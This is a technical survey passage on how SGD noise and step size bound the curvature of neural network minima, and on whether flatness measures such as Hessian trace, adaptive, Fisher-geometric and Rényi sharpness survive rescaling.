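A network's Hessian has a great many eigenvalues, and for full-batch descent the limit applies to each one separately. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, show that SGD also limits them jointly. They consider squared loss and a minimum that fits every example, and they bound the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues:

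‖H‖_F ≤ (1/η) √(B/μ)

The number μ measures how strongly the gradient noise concentrates in steep directions. It was about 1 in their convolutional networks, whatever the network's size. The bound is thus of order √B/η. (The abstract prints √(B/η), but the theorem and its proof give √B/η.)

With μ = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 64, the norm can be at most 80, so the squared eigenvalues sum to at most 6,400. A direction at the full-batch limit of 20 contributes 400, so at most 16 directions can be that steep. In general, the maximum is B/4 when μ = 1. Full-batch descent allows any number of them. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives another limit, of 2/η, on the sum of the eigenvalues at a minimum that is linearly stable for SGD.

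The proof of the Frobenius bound relies on feedback between the noise and the loss. Near a minimum that fits every example, the variance of the noise is roughly proportional to the loss. Noise along a steep direction raises the loss, which in turn makes the noise stronger. When the curvature exceeds the limit, the expected loss grows exponentially. Wu, Wang and Su ran full-batch gradient descent almost to convergence and then switched to SGD at the same learning rate, and SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. They also prove that noise of bounded strength could raise the loss only linearly with time. An equilibrium argument that assumes the noise has the same strength everywhere therefore leaves out the feedback that drives SGD away from sharp minima so quickly.

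### The edge of stability

Training often ends near these limits, although an upper bound alone doesn't explain why. Wu, Ma and E ran full-batch gradient descent at several learning rates until the training loss fell below 0.0001, and averaged the final sharpness over five runs.

| Learning rate η | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, Fashion-MNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
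| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

These runs had no batch noise, yet their final sharpness varied by a factor of more than 100. At every learning rate except the highest that worked, there were flatter minima that only runs with larger steps reached. Descent with small steps ended at minima about as sharp as the step size allowed.

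*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) recounts how Cohen and colleagues documented the change in sharpness during full-batch training in 2021. Early in training the sharpness rises steadily, which is called progressive sharpening. Once it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size, it oscillates in a narrow band around that value. In this state, called the edge of stability, the training loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer stretches.

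On a pure quadratic, training diverges if the sharpness S exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why a network's training usually doesn't diverge when this happens, and Liao and colleagues extend their analysis to SGD. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction.

1. Ordinary descent on the loss also increases S, at a rate of ηr per step.
2. When S exceeds 2/η, x flips sign and grows at every step.
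3. The oscillation adds about ½Sx² to the loss. Descent can reduce this term by lowering S, so it moves the weights towards lower sharpness. The drop in S per step is ηcx²/2, where c is the squared length of the gradient of S.
4. Once S is below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and sharpening resumes.

The forces balance when r = cx²/2, which gives x² = 2r/c. This self-stabilisation depends on the curvature changing from place to place, so it cannot occur in a purely quadratic model of the loss.

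### Where SGD settles

With small batches, the sharpness usually levels off below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for the quantity that does reach the limit. A step on a batch with gradient g and Hessian H_B changes that batch's own loss by about −η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀH_B g. Averaged over batches, this change is negative exactly when

average of gᵀH_B g / average of ‖g‖² < 2/η

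They call the left-hand side batch sharpness. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along the step that the batch itself produces.

The experiments used a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network, trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss and a constant learning rate η. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size. Ordinary sharpness settled below that level, and it settled lower for smaller batches. Raising the learning rate or cutting the batch size mid-run made the training loss spike before batch sharpness returned to 2/η. Ordinary sharpness was below 2/η before and after the change, so a limit on it alone cannot account for the spike.

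In the two-kind example above, batch sharpness is 2a for B = 1, so it reaches 2/η exactly where SGD becomes unstable. For B = 4 it is 1.4a, so it reaches 2/η = 20 at a = 14.3, close to but below the true limit of 16.

Liao and colleagues calculated how far below 2/η the ordinary sharpness settles. Batch noise adds η²s² to the mean of x² at every step, where s² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. For x² to stay constant, the oscillation must shrink a little between kicks, which requires S to be slightly below 2/η. Combining this with x² = 2r/c gives

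gap = η c s² / (4r)

Since s² is proportional to 1/B, the gap is proportional to η/B when r and c stay the same. The learning rate sets the ceiling, and the temperature T therefore determines how far below it SGD settles.

The formula assumes that the landscape around the trajectory is roughly constant and that only one eigenvalue is near the limit. Liao and colleagues tested it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, mostly with squared loss and η = 0.01, for which 2/η is 200. A fully connected network with two hidden layers reached a sharpness of 207.8 with full-batch descent, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. A convolutional network reached about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. The gap between full-batch and mini-batch sharpness shrank as B to the power −1.27, where the formula gives −1. This supports the scaling, but the size of the gap is a weaker test because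 the prediction is sensitive to how r is measured.

Andreyev and Beneventano found no power law of this kind. The disagreement may come partly from how each group measured the gap. Andreyev and Beneventano measured it from 2/η, while Liao and colleagues measured it from the full-batch sharpness, which was slightly higher. Measured from 2/η, the gap is negative for the run with batches of 1,000.

The mechanism is also disputed. The formula depends only on the strength of the noise along the sharpest direction, so artificial noise of the same strength there should lower the sharpness just as much. Andreyev and Beneventano replaced batch sampling with several kinds of Gaussian noise and compared them with SGD at B = 16. The sharpness settled well below 2/η only when the noise came from randomly reweighting the examples, which also changes the curvature at each step. When they added noise directly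 to the gradient, the sharpness stayed near 2/η. This doesn't refute the formula, because the added noise was either equally strong for all weights or independent between them, and it may have been too weak along the sharpest direction. A decisive test would need to match the strength of SGD's noise in that direction.

### Momentum reverses its effect

Most practical training adds momentum, in which each step also includes a fraction β of the previous one. In full-batch descent, this raises the limit on sharpness from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that with small batches momentum instead lowers the level at which batch sharpness settles, to about 2(1 − β)/η. For η = 0.005 and β = 0.9, the level is 400 without momentum, 760 with momentum in full-batch descent, and about 40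 with momentum and small batches.

The reason is that momentum repeats each random kick over many later steps, so the noise acts as if the learning rate were η/(1 − β). For a single weight, Andreyev and colleagues derive a formula that covers both regimes. Applied to the two-kind example with η = 0.1, it gives these limits on a:

| Batch size | No momentum | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
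| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 32 | 19.4 | 23.8 |
| Full batch | 20 | 38 |

Momentum tightens the limit at batch sizes below 19 and loosens it at larger ones. In their experiments, mainly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss, the small-batch level applied up to batches of about 16, followed by a broad transition. They note that much of practical CIFAR-10 training falls within that transition, so whether momentum favours flatter or sharper regions depends on the settings.

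### What the argument assumes

The stability conditions for SGD assume that the minimum fits every example, so that each example's gradient is zero there. If the gradients are nonzero and only cancel on average, the noise persists and SGD keeps fluctuating around the minimum, however flat it is. This is common when some data are wrongly labelled, and the next section shows that the resulting noise can favour either flat or sharp solutions.

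The minimum must also have curvature. Wu, Ma and E used squared loss even for classification because the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss vanishes as that loss approaches zero, so there is no curvature for the quadratic approximation to describe. Cross-entropy loss still has curvature if training stops earlier, as in some of the experiments by Liao and colleagues. Training hinge loss to exactly zero leaves no curvature to limit.

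The evidence for the edge of stability in SGD comes from image classification with fairly small networks. Andreyev and Beneventano list language tasks, very large models and adaptive optimisers such as Adam as untested.

### From a curvature limit to performance on new data

Under these conditions, SGD does favour flatter regions, though not only because of its noise. Large steps keep training out of sharp regions even without noise, and small batches usually reduce the sharpness further. Showing that flatness improves predictions requires a separate argument.

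Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, offer one. A network's first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix, so a small change to the input has the same effect as a suitable small change to those weights. Take f(x) = vwx, with two weights v and w. Its derivative with respect to w is vx and its derivative with respect to x is vw, so the second is w/x times the first. At a minimum that fits every example with squared loss, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This gives, for a network with first-layer weights W₁,

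average ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) × Tr(H)

The function a network computes at a flat minimum therefore changes slowly with its input, at least near the training examples, provided the first-layer weights are not large. The prediction for a new input close to a training example should then be close to the correct one.

How much this guarantees depends on the data. If all but a small fraction ε of new inputs lie within a distance δ of some training example, Ma and Ying's bound on the test loss is of order P^(1/k) δ² + ε, where P is the number of training examples and k is the order of stability (k = 2 is the squared-distance condition used above). The bound is useful when the training set covers the possible inputs densely, as it can when the data lie on a surface of low dimension. This is a strong assumption for photographs, which vary in many ways. The factor ‖W₁‖ is also a weakness,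 because it can be enlarged without changing the function. Ma and Ying reply that SGD tends to keep layers balanced, and in their Fashion-MNIST network the norm rose only from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps.

Direct tests show that escaping a minimum that exceeds these limits improves test accuracy only slightly. Wu, Ma and E trained a network on Fashion-MNIST with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.1, reaching a sharpness of 19.7, a non-uniformity of 45.2 and a test accuracy of 80.04%. At that learning rate, the limits on non-uniformity are 10 for B = 1 and 20 for B = 4, so SGD should leave this minimum. It did, and the runs ended at 80.73% for B = 1 and 80.40% for B = 4. Continuing with full-batch descent at η = 0.3, which also forces an escape, gave 80.26%. The theory correctly predicted which runs would leave, but accuracy rose by at most 0.7 points.

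The edge of stability also does not help all examples equally. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network with full-batch descent on 10,000 images of cars and trucks. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they continued one copy of the run at the edge and halved the learning rate of another, which doubled the limit and let the sharpness rise again. The copy at the edge fitted mislabelled and artificially extreme images faster, while the other was faster on typical images and those near the boundary between the classes. With cross-entropy loss, only the mislabelled images gained from staying at the edge, and fitting wrong labels sooner would not be expected to improve generalisation.

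## How label noise sends SGD towards flat or sharp solutions

The curvature limits determine which minima SGD must leave, but they don't make it move between the minima where it can stay. Once SGD fits every example, its noise disappears. But if the labels contain random errors that differ from step to step, the network can never fit them, and SGD keeps moving among solutions that fit the true labels perfectly. A 2021 theory shows that this movement leads to flatter solutions. A 2026 theory shows that it can also lead to sharper ones, depending on which of the network's outputs have label errors.

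### Drift towards a smaller Hessian trace

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, analyse a training method that deliberately adds errors to the labels. At each step, the method draws a batch, randomly raises or lowers each label by σ, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the squared loss using the altered labels.

The loss ½h(s)x², with weights x and s, illustrates the mechanism. Every point with x = 0 is a perfect fit, so these points form the floor of a valley that runs along s. The curvature across the valley is h(s).

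1. The label errors kick x away from the floor. As in the calculation by Jastrzębski and colleagues, the effect of curvature cancels for small steps, and x fluctuates with variance Tσ²/2 in steep and gentle valleys alike, where T is the temperature.
2. The gradient along the valley is ½h′(s)x². It is zero on the floor, but x is almost never exactly zero, so the gradient averages ¼Tσ²h′(s).
3. Descent follows this gradient downhill, towards values of s where h is smaller and the valley is wider.

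Jastrzębski and colleagues described a single bowl-shaped minimum, with nothing to push SGD out of it. Here the minima are connected, so a small average force can move the weights from one to another.

In a full network with small steps, SGD with label noise approximately follows gradient descent on

L(w) + Tσ² × ¼Tr(H)

where Tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This is a different measure from the largest eigenvalue, though the two become closely related at large steps. In general, an eigenvalue h adds −log(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) to the penalty instead of h/4. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 2 costs 0.53 instead of 0.5, while a curvature of 18 costs 11.5 instead of 4.5. The cost becomes infinite at the stability limit 2/η = 20.

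The proof assumes that perfect fits exist, that SGD starts close to one, and that the learning rate stays a fixed fraction below the stability limit. The loss must not be extremely flat just above its minimum. The network's output must be a smooth function of the weights, which rules out units with a kink, such as the ReLU, which outputs max(0, input). Under these conditions, SGD comes near a point where the penalised loss is approximately stationary, but that point need not be the flattest perfect fit.

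Damian and colleagues extend the result to classification, where the errors are flipped labels. If each label of a two-class task flips with probability 0.2, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest at an output of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the correct class. The outputs no longer grow without limit, and the loss has curvature at its minimum.

They tested the theory on an 18-layer network and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or weight decay. They started from two solutions that classified every training image correctly but did badly on new ones. The first, with 76% test accuracy, came from full-batch gradient descent. The second, with 48%, came from making the network memorise random labels before training it on the true ones. Ordinary SGD would stay at either solution. With 20% of labels flipped at random during training, SGD left both. Starting from the first, it matched the accuracy of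 normal SGD training, and starting from the second, it came within one percentage point. The Hessian trace fell as test accuracy rose, and the effect was stronger at higher learning rates.

This is good evidence that noise affects flatness in a network of realistic size. It is weaker evidence that flatness affects generalisation, because label flipping, like changing the batch size, altered sharpness and accuracy together.

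### Ordinary batch noise gives no such drift

*Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) compares several kinds of noise in the limit of small steps, starting near the perfect fits. With learning rate η and noise variance σ², label noise moves the weights along the perfect fits over about 1/(η²σ²) steps. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, takes about 1/(ησ²) steps, so it is about 100 times faster when η = 0.01. Noise from random batches causes no movement on either time scale, and Shalova and colleagues conclude that regularisation requires additional noise.

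Batch noise can also push the weights in no consistent direction. For a general kind of noise, Damian and colleagues find that the penalty changes as the weights move, and construct an example in which small-batch SGD cycles forever. The label-noise theorem therefore doesn't explain why ordinary SGD, run on correct labels until the model fits them, would end in a flat region.

### Gradient fluctuation as a rival to flatness

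Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that SGD has no built-in preference for flatness. They start from an approximation in which SGD with a small learning rate minimises the training loss plus a penalty on the size of batch gradients, the same penalty that Geiping and colleagues added to full-batch training. If the labels contain noise that the network cannot fit, this penalty stays positive even at the best solutions. Among solutions with equal loss, SGD then favours the one where gradients vary least between batches.

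Gradient fluctuation and flatness are easy to confuse because minimising one sometimes minimises the Hessian trace, the usual measure of the other. For squared loss, let gⱼ be the average squared length of the gradient of output j with respect to the weights. At a perfect fit to the true labels, the Hessian trace is the sum of the gⱼ. If the label errors are independent between outputs, the gradient fluctuation is the sum of sⱼgⱼ, where sⱼ is the variance of the errors in output j. If these variances are equal, the fluctuation is proportional to the trace, so minimising one minimises the other. A network with a single output always meets this condition, and Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier theories of label noise, including the 2021 theorem, covered only single-output networks.

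With unequal variances, SGD has little reason to keep gⱼ small for an output with little noise, and the trace can grow.

### A worked example with three weights

Consider a network with input 1 and two outputs, u₁v and u₂v, which share the weight v. The targets are 3 and 1. Every perfect fit has u₁ = 3/v and u₂ = 1/v, so v alone (taken as positive) determines which one it is. The Hessian trace is

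2v² + u₁² + u₂² = 2v² + 10/v²

which is lowest at v² = √5, where it equals 4√5 ≈ 8.94.

If the label errors have variances s₁ and s₂, the gradient fluctuation with single-example batches is

(s₁ + s₂)v² + (9s₁ + s₂)/v²

which is lowest where v⁴ = (9s₁ + s₂)/(s₁ + s₂).

| Errors in the labels | v² with least fluctuation | Weights v, u₁, u₂ | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both outputs | 2.24 | 1.50, 2.01, 0.67 | 8.94 |
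| Only in the first output | 3 | 1.73, 1.73, 0.58 | 9.33 |
| Only in the second output | 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 12 |

Equal errors lead to the flattest perfect fit. Errors in the second output alone lead to a solution about a third sharper. The general formula of Xu and colleagues gives the same traces, provided that the variance in an output without errors is treated as a number approaching zero, since the formula divides by it. (One of their inequalities, which bounds the trace by the fluctuation, has the two quantities the wrong way round. In this example, the fluctuation must lie between the smallest and the largest error variance times the trace.)

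The update rule gives the same answer without the approximate penalty. Let r₁ and r₂ be the differences between the two outputs and their noisy targets. One step of SGD changes the quantity u₁² + u₂² − v² by exactly

η²[v²(r₁² + r₂²) − (r₁u₁ + r₂u₂)²]

Near a perfect fit, the average of this change is η²[(s₁ + s₂)v² − s₁u₁² − s₂u₂²], which is zero exactly where the fluctuation is lowest. If SGD starts at the flattest solution and only the second output has errors, with variance 1, the change is positive, so v shrinks and the solution becomes sharper. The drift is slow. With η = 0.01, v² takes about 90,000 steps to fall from 2.24 to 1.1.

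The sharpening has no upper limit in general. If the second target is 0.1 instead of 1 and only that output has label errors, SGD goes to v² = 0.1, where the trace is 90.3, compared with 8.5 at the flattest perfect fit.

But all these solutions give the same two outputs, so their sharpness doesn't affect their predictions. The same is true in the model that Xu and colleagues solve, a deep linear network whose labels come from a linear rule plus noise. Such a network multiplies the input by several weight matrices in turn. If the inputs vary in every direction, its perfect fits all have the same matrix product and differ only in how they divide it among the layers. The model can therefore show which curvature SGD selects, but not whether that choice affects generalisation.

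### Tests of the fluctuation theory

Xu and colleagues prove that in their deep linear network, all solutions with minimal fluctuation have the same Hessian eigenvalues, wherever training started. These solutions are the flattest perfect fits only if the label noise is equally strong in all output directions. Otherwise, their sharpness rises with the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance, at least as fast as the square root of that ratio and at most in proportion to it.

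They trained a three-layer linear network with two outputs. In one run, the label noise had a standard deviation of 10 in both outputs, and the Hessian trace settled at its minimum, which is 12 according to the formula. In the other run, they reduced the standard deviation in the second output to 0.1, and the network became sharper. The formula gives a trace of about 258 here. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through, the sharpening stopped. This differs from the rise in sharpness that leads to the edge of stability, which also happens in full-batch training.

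They ran similar comparisons on several non-linear networks:

- a two-layer ReLU network with 4 hidden units, which learned from the outputs of a network with 100;
- a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST, with noise ten times stronger for five of the digits than for the other five;
- a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time;
- a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

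In all of them, noise that was more unequal across outputs led to sharper solutions, with both squared loss and cross-entropy. The effect levelled off when the noise was very unequal, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the very long training that the sharpest solutions require.

The tests support the direction of the effect, but the runs with unequal noise also had less noise in total, so either difference could explain the result. The total fell because the noise was lower in some outputs and never higher in others. In the linear model, only the ratio matters for the final sharpness, but nobody has proved this for the other networks. Runs with equal total noise would settle the question. Xu and colleagues also report no test error, so the experiments test only the first link, from label noise to sharpness.

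### Noise that acts like a smaller initialisation

A third solvable model does give a prediction about new data, and its main theorem doesn't involve flatness. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) studies a linear model that predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, β = p² − q². All weights start at the same value a. The labels contain no errors, so the only noise comes from drawing one example at a time.

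When gradient descent takes very small steps, the starting value a determines which perfect fit it finds. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 2. A large a leads towards the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, (0.4, 0.8). A small a leads towards the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 1). The second solution is sparse, meaning that many of its coefficients are zero.

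SGD ends up where gradient descent would have ended from a smaller starting value. For one example with input x and prediction error r, a step multiplies p by 1 − ηrx and q by 1 + ηrx. The product pq is therefore multiplied by 1 − η²r²x², which is never above 1 for reasonable step sizes. Gradient descent with very small steps leaves pq at a², while SGD keeps reducing it for as long as there are errors to correct. Added up over training, the effective starting value is

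a × exp(−2η m ∫L dt)

where m is the mean square of the input in question and ∫L dt is the training loss accumulated over time (steps times η). With η = 0.1, m = 1 and an accumulated loss of 10, the effective starting value is 0.14a.

Surprisingly, the formula implies that the more slowly the loss falls, the sparser the solution. This dynamical account is compatible with the finding that batch noise causes no drift along the set of perfect fits, because the benefit builds up before the network fits its data and stops growing once it does.

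Pesme and colleagues tested this on 40 examples with 100 coefficients, of which only 5 were nonzero in the true rule. SGD had a lower validation loss than full-batch descent at every starting value they tried. They then computed the effective starting value from one SGD run, and full-batch descent started from that value reached about the same solution as SGD. Adding label noise made the solutions even sparser, since it keeps the accumulated total growing, but too much noise slowed training or prevented convergence.

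The benefit depends on the true rule being sparse, because a preference for few nonzero coefficients helps only when few coefficients matter. Flatness is also more relevant than the theorem suggests. At a perfect fit in this model, the Hessian trace is twice the sum of m√(β² + 4p²q²) over the coefficients. If all inputs have the same mean square, the flattest perfect fit is therefore the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. A defender of the static account can say that SGD found a flatter solution, and the experiments here cannot rule that out.

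Another weakness of the 2021 analysis is that it replaces SGD with a continuous random process that is accurate only for very small steps. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) derive equations that become exact at a fixed step size as the number of coefficients grows. In their simulations, these equations followed SGD closely at large steps, where the 2021 approximation got worse. They also found phases at large step sizes in which the loss rose sharply while the Hessian trace fell.

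Their theory assumes normally distributed inputs and a fresh example at every step. They leave the question of which solution SGD selects to future work, so the sparsity result still depends on small step sizes.

### How far the solvable models carry over

The most direct obstacle to applying the 2021 theorem to ordinary training is that it needs new label errors at every step. In an ordinary dataset a wrong label stays the same throughout training, and a large network can memorise it, after which the noise from it disappears. The fluctuation theory also covers fixed errors, but only when the network cannot fit them. That condition plausibly holds for language models, which see most text once and can't know the next word for certain. Xu and colleagues suggest that the imbalance between predictable words such as "the" and unpredictable nouns and verbs may explain why transformers become sharper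 during training, but they have not tested this on a language model.

The fluctuation theory and the sparsity theorem also both describe training with small learning rates, while practical training often runs close to the stability limit. A drift towards sharper solutions would reach that limit, and Xu and colleagues say that very large learning rates may suppress this drift.

*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) proves that with label noise, Adam minimises a different penalty from SGD's, one more closely related to sparsity. This is a reason not to apply the Hessian-trace result directly to the many networks trained with Adam.

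The link between noise and initialisation is the least certain to carry over to other models. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) supports it in a somewhat richer model, where label noise moves training from the lazy regime, in which the weights barely change, to one in which the network learns new features, as a smaller initialisation would. Whether the link holds for non-linear networks and classification is still an open question. Pesme and colleagues expect the benefit of SGD to vanish in the lazy regime. In deep networks trained with hinge loss, more noise and a smaller initialisation can have opposite effects on test error.

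## Rescaling a network changes its sharpness but not its function

In the three-weight example above, label noise could make a solution sharper without changing its outputs. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) had already shown in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the weights of a trained ReLU network can make the solution arbitrarily sharp, as measured by the Hessian, without changing any predictions. This threatens the second link, from flatness to performance on new data, because the original and rescaled networks have the same test error.

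### Sharper copies of the same network

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number c also multiplies its output by c. If we multiply all the weights of one layer by c and divide all the weights of the next layer by c, the two changes cancel for every input.

The smallest example has two layers with one weight each and outputs abx. (The ReLU makes no difference as long as the weights and inputs are positive.) If the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly and computes the same function, f(x) = x. At such a point the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 0, in the direction tangent to the curve of perfect fits, and a² + b².

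| Weights (a, b) | Sharpness a² + b² | Largest loss within distance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.0001 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.005 |
| (100, 0.01) | 10,000 | 0.5 |

Rescaling also increases finite-radius sharpness, shown in the last column. At (100, 0.01), a move of 0.01 can set b to zero, which makes the output zero for every input. Dinh and colleagues use the same trick in general: they shrink one layer until a move within the allowed distance can set it to zero. This also works for the box that Keskar and colleagues used in 2016, but Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for the version that searches only random directions.

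Rescaling a deep network can make many directions steep, not just a few. We can shrink every layer except the one with the fewest weights and enlarge that one to keep the function the same. If the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, this pushes at least r − n eigenvalues above any level we choose. With r = 10,000 and n = 640, that is at least 9,360 steep directions.

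Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 definition of a flat minimum, a large connected region of similar error, fails in a different way. In the example, the region with loss below 0.005 is the strip between ab = 0.9 and ab = 1.1. Its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. Each further tenfold increase in a adds the same area, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network whose layers are both nonzero has such a region of infinite volume, so all these minima are equally flat under this definition.

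Ordinary training can also reach copies of different sharpness. With very small steps, gradient descent on the example keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting weights determine where it ends. From (0.5, 0.5) it reaches (1, 1), with sharpness 2. From (3, 0) it reaches about (3.02, 0.33), with sharpness 9.2. The curvature limit prevents full-batch descent with η = 0.1 from staying where the sharpness exceeds 20, but the sharpest copies where it can stay are still 10 times as sharp as the flattest. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that such differences are common between networks trained with different optimisers.

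### Writing the same model in other coordinates

Dinh and colleagues add a broader objection. Suppose a loss has two minima, at w = 1 and w = 8, with the same curvature h. If we write the weight as w = u³ and train u instead, the model can represent the same functions, but the curvature at a minimum is multiplied by (dw/du)², which is 9 at w = 1 and 144 at w = 8. The two minima now differ in curvature by a factor of 16, although their predictions are unchanged.

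Weight normalisation, one such rewriting that engineers use in practice, writes a weight vector w as a length s times a direction v/‖v‖. Multiplying v by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged and divides its curvature with respect to v by 100. The rescaling has the same effect at any minimum, whether the network there generalises well or badly.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* argues that flatness is consistent if we convert distances along with the weights. A move of 0.01 in w corresponds to a move of about 0.0033 in u at the first minimum and 0.0008 at the second, and the two minima are equally flat again when we use these converted distances. This answers the objection about coordinates but not the one about rescaling. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are in the same coordinates, and their sharpness still differs by a factor of 50 when we measure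 distance the same way at both. We therefore still have to choose how to measure distance and justify that choice.

### Adaptive sharpness

The best-known choice is adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021. Since it moves each weight in proportion to its size, replace a by a(1 + s) and b by b(1 + t) in the example. At a perfect fit the loss becomes

½((1 + s)(1 + t) − 1)² ≈ ½(s + t)²

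This expression no longer contains the weights a and b. Its Hessian with respect to s and t has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so adaptive sharpness is 2 at (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and every other perfect fit.

Adaptive sharpness can also distinguish solutions that ordinary sharpness cannot. The linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the first section, with input (1, 1) and target 1, has ordinary sharpness 2 at every perfect fit. Its adaptive sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is 0.5 at (½, ½) and 13 at (3, −2).

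However, this ranking depends on the input coordinates. If we instead feed the model the sum and difference of the two inputs, the same two functions have weights (½, 0) and (½, 2.5), and both have an adaptive sharpness of 1.

Adaptive sharpness changes under another symmetry of classification networks. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) considers adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class. This raises all class scores equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but a quantity used as a stand-in for flatness can grow without limit. Adaptive sharpness has the same problem. With two classes and one feature, predictions depend only on the difference between the two weights, so (0.5, −0.5) and (10.5, 9.5) give the same predictions. Adaptive sharpness is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for the first pair and 200.5 for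 the second, while ordinary sharpness is the same for both. The paper's repair is to subtract the average over classes before measuring.

### Fisher-geometric sharpness

A more ambitious approach measures distance by how much the predictions change. The Fisher information matrix G does this. It averages, over inputs and over the outcomes the network considers likely, the outer product of the gradient of the log-probability with itself. It is large in directions where a small move changes the predicted probabilities a lot. Ahmed and colleagues define Fisher-geometric sharpness as

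Tr(G⁻¹H)

which is roughly the curvature of the loss per unit of change in the predictions. Rewriting the weights multiplies G and H by the same factors, and these cancel in the trace. The Hessian also acquires an extra term, but that term contains the gradient, which is zero at a minimum.

The difficulty is that G has no inverse, because the predictions don't change along a rescaling direction and G is therefore zero in that direction. Dinh and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that this metric is singular for ReLU networks. The theorems of Ahmed and colleagues assume that G is invertible near every minimum, which excludes the ReLU networks for which the problem arose.

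We could leave out the directions where G is zero. But if we treat the output abx as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, G equals H at every perfect fit, so the measure is 1 at all of them. G also equals H in any network that fits its data exactly under squared loss, if G is averaged over the training inputs, so the measure only counts the directions with nonzero curvature. With cross-entropy loss, which Ahmed and colleagues use, G and H can differ, so the measure may be more informative.

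Their theorem that SGD's long-run distribution favours minima flat by this measure also has a gap in its proof. The proof assumes noise shaped like G but then uses the density exp(−(B/η)L), which has the right form only for noise that is equally strong in all directions. For noise shaped like the Hessian, the calculation by Jastrzębski and colleagues gives equal fluctuations in steep and gentle directions, whereas this density gives smaller ones in steep directions. Their bound on the generalisation gap, as printed, has the sharpness in a denominator, so it gets tighter as minima get sharper, which is the opposite of the stated conclusion.

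Ahmed and colleagues estimated only the diagonals of G and H and added a small constant to G to avoid dividing by nearly zero. On MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised Fisher-geometric sharpness from 388 to 71,656, while test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.7%. The ordinary Hessian trace also rose, from 0.8 to 143.7. In all their MNIST runs the new measure was about 500 times the trace, so both ranked the networks in the same order, possibly because the added constant, rather than G, made up most of the denominator. On CIFAR-10, the run with the lowest Fisher-geometric sharpness had the worst accuracy, 60.9%, which they attribute to unstable training at a high learning rate.

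They also rescaled the layers of a trained network directly. The ordinary measure rose greatly, while their estimate changed much less.

### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, change what the measure is about. They argue that generalisation depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions, rather than on how large it is. For one layer, they divide each Hessian eigenvalue λᵢ by the sum of all of them to get shares pᵢ, which add up to 1. The Rényi entropy of order q is

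log(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q)

and Rényi sharpness is minus this number. It is lowest when all eigenvalues are equal.

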